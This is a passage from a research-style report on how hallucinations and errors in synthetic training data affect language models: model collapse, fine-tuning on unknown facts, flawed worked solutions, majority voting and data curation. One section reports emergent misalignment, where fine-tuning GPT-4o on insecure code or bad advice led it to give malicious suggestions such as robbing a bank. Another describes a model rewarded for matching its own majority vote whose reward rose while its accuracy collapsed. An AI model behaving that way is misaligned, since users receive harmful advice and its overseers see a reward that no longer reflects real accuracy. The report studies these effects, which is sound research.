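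The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they measured different things. All 14 of DatologyAI's tests are multiple choice, and most of the tests cover common sense, reading or school science. Predicting ordinary web text also requires knowing what people write about, including names and subjects that a textbook leaves out.

Results from Niklaus and colleagues support this explanation. Their student trained on Cosmopedia alone scored 2.3 on TriviaQA, while students trained on ordinary web collections scored between 10.8 and 14.6. Students trained on two rephrased corpora, REWIRE and NVIDIA's, scored 11.6 and 10.0. Training on text written from memory therefore led to much worse factual recall than training on rephrased text, although the overall averages were closer together.

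The low score seems more likely to come from missing facts than from false ones. A textbook chapter on volcanoes may never mention the singers, football clubs and minor politicians that come up in trivia questions. But a wrong answer on TriviaQA doesn't show whether the student learned something false or never saw the fact. Comparing the wrong answers with the training text would help settle this, as would knowing Cosmopedia's claim error rate.

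### What average scores leave out

Generators make most of their mistakes about obscure subjects, but most benchmark questions are about familiar ones. If a student had learned a false fact about 5 percent of obscure subjects, and 2 percent of a benchmark's questions were about such subjects, the student's score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the typical difference between runs with different random seeds in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments.

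The success of rephrasing is also weak evidence on whether hallucinations in training text matter. A rephrased corpus takes most of its facts from its sources, so the fact that models learn well from it doesn't show that they would learn well from textbooks a model wrote from memory, or from rephrased text in which the generator was allowed to fill gaps.

None of the studies described here trained a second student model on the same corpus with its false claims corrected, so none isolates the effect of hallucinations. They change the text's style, length, variety, subject matter and amount of repetition along with its error rate, and some of those changes clearly help. A good score therefore shows that the corpus as a whole was worth using, but a student trained on the same corpus with fewer errors might have scored higher.

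### Errors over several generations

In most of these experiments, one generator writes the training text for one student. Errors can build up if that student then writes the training text for the next student, and so on.

Random sampling can change how common an error is even if no generator makes a new mistake. Suppose ten documents state a fact, nine correctly and one wrongly. A student that has matched these frequencies and samples at a temperature of 1 writes ten new documents. On average one of them is wrong, but there is a 35 percent chance that none is and a 7 percent chance that three or more are. The next student trains on these new documents. After enough generations all ten documents agree, and there is a 10 percent chance that they agree on the error.

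The average error rate stays at 10 percent throughout, but when a fact is wrong, all the documents that cover it now contain the same error, so a student model can no longer learn the right answer from the majority. Geneticists call the same process drift when it happens to genes in a small population. It is slow for well-known facts, taking roughly a hundred times as many generations when 1,000 documents cover a fact as when ten do.

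Sampling can also remove a fact. If a fact is expected to appear twice on average in the next corpus, there is about a 14 percent chance that it won't appear at all. With 20 expected appearances, the chance is about two in a billion. A fact that disappears can't return unless someone adds outside text, and a later generator asked about it will have to guess.

Systematic errors accumulate differently from sampling errors. Suppose each generator gets wrong 2 percent of the facts that were correct in its training text, and its successors keep those errors. If each generator gets different facts wrong, about 10 percent of facts are wrong after five generations and 18 percent after ten. If every generator gets the same 2 percent wrong, the total stays at 2 percent. Sampling and systematic errors can reinforce each other, because sampling can make a wrong answer the most common one, and a student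 using a low temperature will then repeat it every time.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10 percent of the original text in each generation. The main experiment is an extreme case, because developers don't normally train only on the latest model's output.

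### Keeping the real text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They studied both replacing the training data in every generation and adding each new synthetic set to all the earlier data. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations under replacement, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error under accumulation. Small language models trained on children's stories also got worse under replacement but not under accumulation.

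The limit exists because each new synthetic set makes up a smaller share of the total. In the proof, the data added in the nth generation contribute an error proportional to 1/n², and the sum of these errors is finite. But the proof assumes that each generation adds random noise independent of the earlier noise. It is therefore a version of the averaging argument and does not guarantee a limit on the error from a mistake that every generator repeats.

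*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, deals with errors that don't cancel. They proved, also for regression, that even a small share of synthetic data, such as 1 percent, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, if the synthetic data follow a different pattern from the real data. Similarly, if 99 percent of height measurements average the true 170 centimeters and 1 percent average 180, collecting more of both brings the estimated average closer to 170.1 rather than 170.

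"Collapse" here means that progress stops at some remaining error, which may be tiny, not that the model starts to write nonsense. The result also applies poorly to single facts, because conflicting answers such as years don't get averaged the way heights do. If 1 percent of texts give the wrong year, a student model that picks the most common answer still gets it right.

The share of human text does matter when new errors arise in every generation. Suppose each generator turns 2 percent of its correct statements into false ones, and accurate human text makes up a fixed share of every training set. With half human text, the share of false statements in the training set levels off at about 2 percent. With a tenth, it levels off at about 15 percent, and with none it keeps rising. These figures apply to a fact only if the human text mentions it. If half of a corpus is human text but none of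 that text mentions a particular minor chemist, the generators' errors about her would accumulate as if the corpus were entirely synthetic.

Niklaus and colleagues found no harm from small or large shares of synthetic text over a single generation. When they varied the share from 10 to 90 percent, the average score rose from 15.1 to a plateau of about 16.8 between 60 and 80 percent. In a separate experiment with another generator, removing the web text completely lowered the score by 0.1 to 2 points, depending on the format. Kang and colleagues also saw no decline from rephrased text, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

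Niklaus and colleagues ran what amounts to a small test of second-generation synthetic text when they had Gemma 3 rewrite Cosmopedia's textbooks, which Mixtral had written. A student model trained on equal parts of the original and rewritten textbooks averaged 10.4, compared with 10.3 for the originals alone, so the rewriting did no visible damage. Replacing the original textbooks in this mixture with good human-written web pages raised the average to 13.9 and the TriviaQA score from 5.8 to 12.9, restoring most of the factual recall that the textbooks lacked.

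A model trained on model-written text is likely to lose facts before it loses fluency, because grammar and ordinary phrasing appear on every page, while a minor chemist's birth date may appear only twice in the whole corpus. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), Keisha, Wu and colleagues describe this pattern in models trained repeatedly on synthetic text. They distinguish an early stage in which knowledge survives, a middle stage in which answers become less accurate but still read well, and a late stage in which the model stops following instructions. A developer who checks only whether the text reads well would miss the errors in the middle stage. The timing of the decline depended on the wording of the instructions, and training on synthetic text from a single subject area slowed it.

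## Why the same errors can matter more in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on selected examples, usually questions or instructions paired with the answers they want. The sets in the experiments below contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of examples, and developers often train the model on each set several times. One false answer among 5,000 is therefore a much larger share of the training than one false page among 100 million. The false answer also comes late in training, and Wei and colleagues found that models remember late items better.

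Fine-tuning also teaches a model how to answer, including how much detail to give and whether to admit that it doesn't know. An example can teach a bad habit even if every fact in it is correct.

### True facts that the student doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues demonstrated this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) with PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023. They asked the model a large set of factual questions, 170 times each, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers, each with a different share of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

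The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the set, when its test results peaked, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the set made almost no difference to those results. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test results were worse. When the set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5 percent at the peak to 25.8 percent after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

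Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern in a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the whole set. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 percent. Learning the other half as well should bring it down to 36.4.

The likely explanation is that these examples reward answering without knowledge. If nothing in a model's weights connects a village to its county, training the model to name the county teaches it to produce a plausible name whenever it gets such a question. The habit spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), reports that newly learned names also became more probable in unrelated contexts.

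Replacing the training answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers. When the model didn't know half the training questions, the usual training led to 43 right and 57 wrong answers per 100 test questions. With the replacements, the model gave about 36 right and 22 wrong answers and declined the rest.

These results come from one model and short answers, and the training used 50 passes, far more than the one to three passes in several of the newer experiments below. But they show that the accuracy of a fine-tuning set doesn't determine the accuracy of the model trained on it.

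### Text the model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extended this to longer answers, with three models of about 7 billion parameters. The training texts were biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. Some came from Wikipedia, and the model being trained wrote the rest, ten for each of the same subjects. The researchers split the texts into claims, filtered the claims and had a language model join the remaining ones into paragraphs.

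One filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a claim, to keep the claims that the model seemed to represent as true. A third kept claims at random. All the versions had the same number of claims per text, because shorter answers tend to contain a different proportion of errors than longer ones.

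The table shows hallucination rates for biographies of people who weren't in the training set. A claim counts as a hallucination if the person's Wikipedia page doesn't support it, so some of the claims counted may be true.

| Training text | Mistral, % | Llama 2, % | Gemma, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 70.4 | 68.4 | 74.5 |
| Wikipedia | 45.1 | 67.1 | 63.8 |
| Wikipedia, only claims the model believes | 33.1 | – | 57.4 |
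| Model's own, random claims | 46.6 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Model's own, only claims Wikipedia supports | 30.5 | 39.5 | 42.2 |
| Model's own, only claims the model believes | 23.4 | 34.1 | 37.9 |

(For Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim from Wikipedia.)

The model's own text, filtered by its own beliefs, gave the lowest rate for all three models, although Wikipedia didn't support 14 to 21 percent of the claims in that text. It also gave the lowest rates for plots and medical terms, though in one case by only 0.1 points. Even the random, unchecked claims gave lower rates than Wikipedia text in six of the nine combinations of model and subject.

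Gekhman's result suggests why. Wikipedia's account of an obscure geologist is accurate, but a 7-billion-parameter model has learned little of it, so training on it rewards the model for making specific claims it has no basis for. Training on text that the model already believes doesn't do this, and any false claims in that text do limited damage because the model was already likely to make them. Consistent with this explanation, the belief filter generally helped most on subjects that web text rarely mentions.

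Repetition may account for part of Wikipedia's disadvantage. Each subject had only one Wikipedia text but ten generated ones, and the researchers trained on the Wikipedia texts for more steps to compensate. Training therefore repeated each Wikipedia text many more times than each generated one. In Gekhman's experiment, unknown facts did harm only after many repetitions.

The training that lowered hallucination rates also made biographies less informative and refusals more common. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims, of which Wikipedia supported about 19. After training on its own believed claims, the biographies averaged 10 or 11 claims, of which about 8 had support, and Mistral refused 29 percent of requests instead of 1 percent. The belief filter favors vague claims, such as that someone "published books", and some of the resulting biographies are useless, such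 as one that reads, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

The two filters did about equally well on short trivia questions, which left less room for vagueness. But training Mistral on correct answers from the reference data cut its accuracy from 68 to 44 percent. Training it on its own answers, checked against the reference data, raised its accuracy to 73 percent on the questions it answered, though it declined to answer 19 percent of the questions.

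In this study, the generator and the student were the same model. Developers often use a stronger generator, in which case many of its claims, including false ones, are new to the student. The study therefore gives no reason to expect another model's hallucinations to be harmless. It does suggest that correcting them isn't enough if the student doesn't know the corrected facts either.

### Human-written summaries that add facts

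People can also write examples that teach a model to hallucinate. XSum, a widely used dataset for training models to summarize, consists of BBC news articles. It treats each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the text to summarize. Journalists don't limit the opening sentence to information repeated later, so it may give a person's first name or age that appears nowhere else in the article. The detail is true, but a model can match the summary only by supplying the detail from memory or guessing it.

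Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check summaries by several models and found substantial unsupported content from every model. Models pretrained on other text did better, as one would expect if they more often knew the missing detail. Training the same models on cleaned-up summaries would show how much of the problem came from the training examples.

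These summaries would look accurate to a fact-checker with access to the web. A checker would find the fault only by comparing them with the articles, just as rephrased text has to be compared with its source.

### Added facts that do and don't matter

The effect of an added fact depends on what the student is being trained to do. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber) studies systems that read a text and list the facts in it, such as a person's date of birth. Each training example is a text with a list of its facts. If a generator wrote the text from the list, it may have added facts that aren't on the list.

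To imitate such additions, Rogulsky and colleagues removed one fact from every list that had at least two, so the texts contained facts that the lists omitted. The share of facts that the trained system found fell from 93 to 74 percent, but the facts it listed were almost as accurate as before. Adding a second, unlisted text to each example had nearly the same effect. In a comparison with longer documents, the share fell from 69 to 30 percent when the lists contained fewer than half as many facts.

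They also had Llama 2 add facts to the texts, such as the telephone area codes of Akron, Ohio. Most were kinds of facts that the system wasn't supposed to list, and the share of facts it found fell by only 2 points.

The harmful additions taught the system to skip facts it should have reported, whether or not those facts were true. The large losses come from incomplete lists rather than a generator's false statements, so the experiment is better evidence about mismatches between a text and its labels than about hallucinations in general.

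### Wrong answers in worked solutions

Developers teach models to reason by fine-tuning them on worked solutions from another model, and they usually discard solutions with a wrong final answer. Several experiments suggest that this filter matters less than one might expect.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt 3,000 math problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Student models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. One student trained only on wrong solutions had evidently not memorized the wrong answers, since its accuracy on the training problems themselves rose from 13.1 to 34.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent after training on correct solutions.

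Wrong solutions helped when correct ones were scarce. Adding five wrong solutions for each of 512 correct ones raised average accuracy from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), student models trained on unfiltered solutions also did better than those trained only on solutions with correct answers.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of damage to training data by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 long solutions and averaging its scores on four math tests.

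| Solutions in the training set | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, with 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| Correct, with all digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Correct, with the steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct, with the reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Correct, with out-of-place steps inserted | 44.5 |

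Training on wrong answers lowered the student model's score by 3.2 points, and 2.5 of those points came from three problems on a 30-question test. Putting the steps in the wrong order eliminated the entire benefit of training. Apparently the student could already do the arithmetic in individual steps and was mainly learning how to organize a long solution. Krestnikov's small models had to learn arithmetic from the faulty text, and the most harmful errors in that text followed a rule, which may be why wrong solutions harmed them more.

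A wrong final answer is also a poor guide to the reasoning before it. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examined ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers, all from one generator. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed solutions used overlapping cases to count the ways to choose four school courses and reached the correct total of 9 by luck.

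Solutions that were wrong throughout did substantial harm. Chandra and colleagues had a model write solutions with made-up formulas and false lemmas, then mixed them with solutions that reached the correct answer. A 2-billion-parameter student model scored 12 percent on a math test before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 23 percent when none of the training solutions were flawed, 18 percent when a quarter were, 14 percent when half were and 8 percent when all were.

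*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) found a similar division. Suppose one step of a solution gives 12 + 5 as 18. The error is local if the next step continues from 17, but it spreads if the rest of the solution builds on 18. Models tolerated large numbers of local errors, while errors that spread were much more destructive.

Tolerance for errors also depends on the task. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to hit an exact target, the same small student model scored 36 percent after training on correct solutions and 16 percent after training on wrong ones. Few intermediate steps in a Countdown solution are useful if the result misses the target.

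Chandra and colleagues also compared training on model-written solutions with training on correct human-written ones. On grade-school math, the student model scored 40 percent after training on a larger model's solutions with wrong answers, compared with 29 percent after training on the human solutions. Style seems to explain part of the difference. On a harder set of problems, having a model reword the human solutions raised the student's score from 17 to 20 percent.

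None of this carries over to isolated facts, which a student can't work out for itself.

### Wrong advice and broad changes in behavior

Fine-tuning a model on consistently wrong examples can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

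*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly and gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

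Wang and colleagues then mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. The broad change appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75 percent. At 5 percent, the model's answers still seemed normal, although an internal feature linked to the misbehavior had already become more active. This feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that training on harmful advice strengthens this tendency because imitating them makes the advice easier to predict.

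*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that far fewer bad examples were enough to cause misalignment when no good advice accompanied them. A model trained on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers to about 45 percent of test questions. Training on a random 5 percent of the set, roughly 300 examples, had about the same effect, but training on 1 percent did not. In Wang's experiments, 300 wrong answers among 5,700 right ones produced no visible misalignment. The models and scoring differ, but the comparison suggests that good examples counteract bad ones.

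Some examples also had more effect than others. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the examples that their method rated most influential, the rate fell to about 40 percent. Removing the fifth rated least influential raised it to almost 55 percent.

Ordinary hallucinations are unlikely to have this effect at the same rates. The wrong answers in these sets were bad advice throughout because researchers had asked a model to write them that way. With a claim error rate of 2 percent, nearly half of a generator's 30-claim answers could contain a mistake, well above the 25 percent in the health experiment. But each of those answers would still be mostly good advice with a wrong date or dosage, and the mistakes wouldn't consistently push the user toward harm. What the examples imply about their writer also seems to matter. In Betley's experiments, insecure code did not cause misalignment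 when the user requested it for teaching.

The change was also easy to reverse. Training Wang's insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers from roughly 15 percent to 0.1 percent, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize checking the data they use near the end of training.

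## Deciding what to keep, check and mix

A developer training on model-written text can reduce its errors at several points. The table shows how each choice affects random and systematic errors. Most choices help with both to some degree, but voting can make systematic errors worse.

| Choice | Random errors | Systematic errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a source | fewer | fewer from the generator, but the source's remain | covers only what people have written about |
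| Use several generators | diluted | diluted, unless the generators share them | weaker generators may add errors |
| Vote among samples | mostly removed | strengthened | many times more generation |
| Check with a search, program or proof | removed | removed | a lookup or test for every claim |
| Check with another model | mostly removed | missed if the checker shares them | one more pass over the text |
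| Add human text | outnumbered | outnumbered on facts the human text covers | good human text is scarce |

### Rephrasing a source or writing from memory

A model that is given a source text doesn't have to recall the facts, but a small model may not reproduce them faithfully. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used a model with 1 billion parameters to rewrite web pages as question-and-answer pairs and similar formats. A judging model rated only 34.8 percent of the results as faithful to the page. In 57 percent, the answer was wrong or the page didn't support it.

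Yu and Xiong then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and made faithfulness one of the rewards. The faithful share rose to 96.1 percent, but that figure is probably too high because the judge that measured it also supplied the faithfulness reward. On an independent measure, the share of outputs that kept more than 80 percent of the page's names rose only from 62 to 76 percent.

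Student models with 400 million parameters averaged 50.3 percent on nine tests after training on the web pages and the faithful text. Without the faithfulness reward, only 55 percent of the reformatted text was faithful and the students averaged 48.5 percent. Students trained repeatedly on the original pages averaged 46.8 percent, so even text with many unsupported answers was more useful than repetition. It is unclear whether false facts caused the 1.8-point loss, because scores on two of the three science tests were slightly higher without the reward and the largest drop was on a common-sense test.

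Rephrasing can also leave facts out. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) found that two common rephrasing methods kept 73 and 77 percent of the facts in a sample of Wikipedia articles. These methods tended to lose table rows, exact dates and people mentioned in passing. The team's own method, which first extracts single facts and then has the generator write about each one, kept 85 percent.

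Working from a source takes little compute because a small model can do it. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that FinePhrase's generator produced about 33 million tokens per hour on one graphics processor, while the much larger model that wrote Cosmopedia from memory produced fewer than 2.5 million. Writing from memory makes most sense in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

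### One generator or several

If five generators each write a fifth of the documents and only one gives the wrong year for a treaty, that year appears in at most 20 percent of the documents. The right year will be more common if the other four generators give it. Mixing generators doesn't reduce errors that all five share, like the 104 invented package names in Churilov's study.

Choosing generators from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors only a little. In the regressions by Kim and colleagues, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. Yarin Gal, who worked on the Nature study of model collapse, told Communications of the ACM that companies should take care not to train on text their own models generated. This is sensible advice for avoiding systematic errors, but text from another company's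 model may contain many of the same ones.

### One sample or a vote

Suppose two facts each have two plausible answers, and the generator gives the right one 70 percent of the time for fact A and 30 percent of the time for fact B. If it writes one answer per document, and equally many documents cover each fact, half of its statements are wrong. If it samples 15 answers for each document and writes the most common one, it is right about A 95 percent of the time and about B only 5 percent. Half of the statements are still wrong, but nearly all of the errors are about B, and hardly any documents contradict them.

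*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when there are two possible answers, a majority vote among unlimited samples is wrong whenever a single sample is right less than half the time. As in training, the threshold is lower when wrong answers are scattered, so voting works well in that case and badly when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

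A student model already tends to learn the answer that most of its documents give, so voting before training mainly helps with facts that appear in only one or two documents. Generators often haven't learned such facts, and a vote among 15 guesses is then of little use.

The harm can grow if a model trains on its own majority answers. In a mathematics experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer and ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its reward rose throughout, but its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, about the share of problems whose answer was 1. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports a milder case in a model that reads charts. On chart types where the majority was already wrong, training on majority answers made the model favor those answers more strongly, though the size of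 the effect varied. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majority answers become much more common as questions get harder.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why such training often works anyway. They measured the cosine between the change that majority answers make to a model's weights and the change that correct answers make. A cosine of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means they conflict. The cosine was about 1 for all five models, because the errors on different problems pushed the weights in unrelated directions and canceled out.

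They then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping 20 percent at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping 20 percent by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31 percent, the cosine fell to −0.13, meaning the errors pushed the model away from the correct direction.

Training on majority answers probably helps much less with isolated facts, such as birth dates, than with mathematics. Even in mathematics, training on correct answers worked better over a whole training run. Majority-vote accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent after training on majority answers, and to 84.5 percent after training on correct ones.

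A developer can make voting safer by accepting only clear majorities, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes, but errors the model makes consistently will still be accepted. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) took the votes from a fixed earlier version of the model, which kept training stable. This stops an error from growing during training but doesn't remove it. Wilson and colleagues also found that votes from a fixed model were less useful for training than votes from the current one.

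### Checking the text

A program can check generated text by running code, looking up a package name or testing a link. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. These tools don't share the generator's mistakes, so they catch systematic errors as easily as random ones. But incorrect code can pass incomplete tests, and a valid proof may prove something other than what the text claims.

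For most other facts, the checker has to search for an independent source. The search fails if the top result is a model-written page with the same error. Checking a hundred million documents with 30 claims each would also take 3 billion lookups, which would cost $3 million even at a tenth of a cent each.

Asking another model is cheaper, but that model may share the generator's mistakes. Suppose the checker is wrong about half of the facts the generator gets wrong, and in 60 percent of those cases it has learned the same wrong answer. It would then approve 30 percent of the generator's errors. The 60 percent matches the agreement Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, and the rest of the example is hypothetical.

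A model can catch some of its own errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained eight open models on new facts and found that they learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce it. Recognition lost this advantage over production as training continued, and the advantage doesn't help with a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly. The researcher Yunzhen Feng, in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends combining assessments from several models with human judgments and written rules.

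Checking against a source document depends more on reading than on recall, so errors that the generator and checker share do less damage. The check may make little difference if the generator already makes few errors. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same model extracted the facts and then checked them against the article. About 94 percent of the extracted facts in a hand-checked sample were correct. Leaving out the check lowered student scores on four factual tests by 0.03 to 0.22 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

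### A worked audit

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 claims from a corpus and find 40 false. The claim error rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 5 percent. The developer's filter removes 80 percent of false claims and 5 percent of true ones.

| | True claims | False claims | False, % of remaining claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 960 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Filter catches 80% of all errors | 912 | 8 | 0.9 |
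| Filter catches 80% of random errors, 30% of systematic ones | 912 | 23 | 2.5 |

The last row assumes that 30 of the 40 errors are systematic. The filter then removes 8 of the 10 random errors but only 9 of the 30 systematic ones. Of the 23 errors left, 21 are systematic, so the systematic share rises from 75 to 91 percent.

To find out which row applies, the developer has to test the filter separately on known errors of each kind. Thirty systematic errors are too few for a precise estimate, because a filter that catches 9 of 30 could have a true catch rate from about 17 to 48 percent.

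The filter should also remove individual claims rather than whole documents. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims, and these errors are independent, a document with 30 true claims has a 79 percent chance of being flagged at least once. Discarding every flagged document would throw away most of the accurate ones of that length.

Systematic errors are easier to check because they recur. The developer can group statements about the same fact, sort them by frequency and look up the most common ones. If a false claim appears 500 times, one lookup identifies all 500 copies.

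### How much curation repeated training needs

When models train on earlier models' output for several generations, even a weak outside source of correct answers can be enough if the checking is perfect. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proved this for a four-step procedure.

1. The current model answers every question several times.
2. A checker keeps a correct answer wherever there is one.
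3. An outside source, such as a person, answers the remaining questions. Only a share β of its answers has to be correct.
4. The next model trains on all of these answers together with those from earlier rounds.

To bring the final model's error rate down to ε, the theorem requires at most about

ln(2/ε)/β + 2/β + 1

rounds, if the outside answers get a suitably small weight. For an error rate of 5 percent, that means 13 rounds if half of the outside answers are correct and 58 rounds if only a tenth are. The proof also assumes that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly.

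Amin and colleagues tested versions of the procedure over five rounds with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

| Training | Grade-school math, % correct | Programming, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Own answers, unchecked | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Own correct answers only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus outside answers to hard questions | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| Human-written answers (one round) | 36.9 | 25.8 |

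Checked model-written answers did at least as well as human-written ones. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites this work and a study by Feng and colleagues as evidence that a checked subset can sometimes beat the full human-written set. But the experiment checked mathematics against an answer key and code by running tests, and there is no answer key for a corpus of encyclopedia articles.

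*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the checker is imperfect. The paper proves for linear regression that filtering reduces random error but pulls the model toward the checker's own estimate, where it eventually settles. If a population's true average height is 170 centimeters and the checker's estimate is 171, a model that starts at 175 improves until it reaches about 171, while one that starts at 170.5 gets worse.

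Their experiments with image generators followed this pattern. A generator that began with 500 pictures of handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds with a good checker and came close to one trained on 60,000 real pictures. Generators with weaker checkers stopped improving early or got worse. The result suggests that a developer who uses the same checking model for every generation will gradually train that model's systematic errors into the students.

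### Mixing in human text

Experiments that measured average test scores don't show a single best proportion of rephrased text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found large gains with one-third rephrased text, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60 to 80 percent. In their experiments, human text mainly improved scores on everyday language and common sense. The quality of the human text also mattered. Replacing half of a set of good web pages with rewritten poor ones raised the average score from 11.8 to 13.0, but mixing the same rewrites with poor web pages gave a score of only 9.6.

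For factual errors, the proportion of human text in the whole corpus matters less than its proportion among the documents that cover each fact. Suppose a generator gives the same wrong year in 80 percent of its documents about a treaty, and 97 percent of human documents give the right year. Human text has to make up about 38 percent of the documents about that treaty before the right year becomes the most common. Obscure subjects are the most likely to have too little human text, so a developer with a limited supply should keep the pages about little-known people and places, even if they are badly written, and generate less about subjects that have no human text.

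### What developers report checking

Developers describe several kinds of checks, many of which wouldn't catch a wrong date. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), about a family of Portuguese models, describes filtering synthetic text for quality and comparing strings of 8 to 32 tokens with benchmark questions to keep the models from training on test answers. Niklaus and colleagues made a similar comparison and found 735 overlapping documents per billion tokens in the rephrased text, compared with 841 in its web sources. *A.X K2 Technical Report* states that stronger open models and the company's own models wrote its new synthetic text, which is a choice of generator rather than a check.

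*It's All Training* describes SYNTH, whose developers rely on Wikipedia passages to keep the text accurate and also measured the factual accuracy of the finished models. Tencent's researchers checked each extracted fact against its source. Companies may also do factual checks they don't publish, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such checks are.

### Testing the finished student

A developer can look for damage by training a second student without the suspect text. Both students need the same design, number of tokens and training settings. Other text on the same subjects should replace the suspect text, ideally a corrected version of it, so that only the errors differ. Repeating both runs with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Most developers can afford this only with small models, and finding no damage in a small student doesn't rule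 it out in a large one, which may memorize more of the text.

Falling accuracy on rare facts is one sign of trouble. The developer should sort the test questions by how well known their subjects are, because an average can hide a gain on some subjects and a loss on others. When Wang and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text rephrased by a standard method, its accuracy rose from 11.6 to 14.7 percent on subjects with 100 to 1,000 page views a month, but fell from 50.6 to 48.7 percent on subjects with more than 10,000. Text with many errors about obscure subjects could have the opposite effect. The test also needs many questions, because at an accuracy of about 15 percent, the difference between two students has a margin of error of about 4.4 points with 500 questions and 1.3 points with 5,800.

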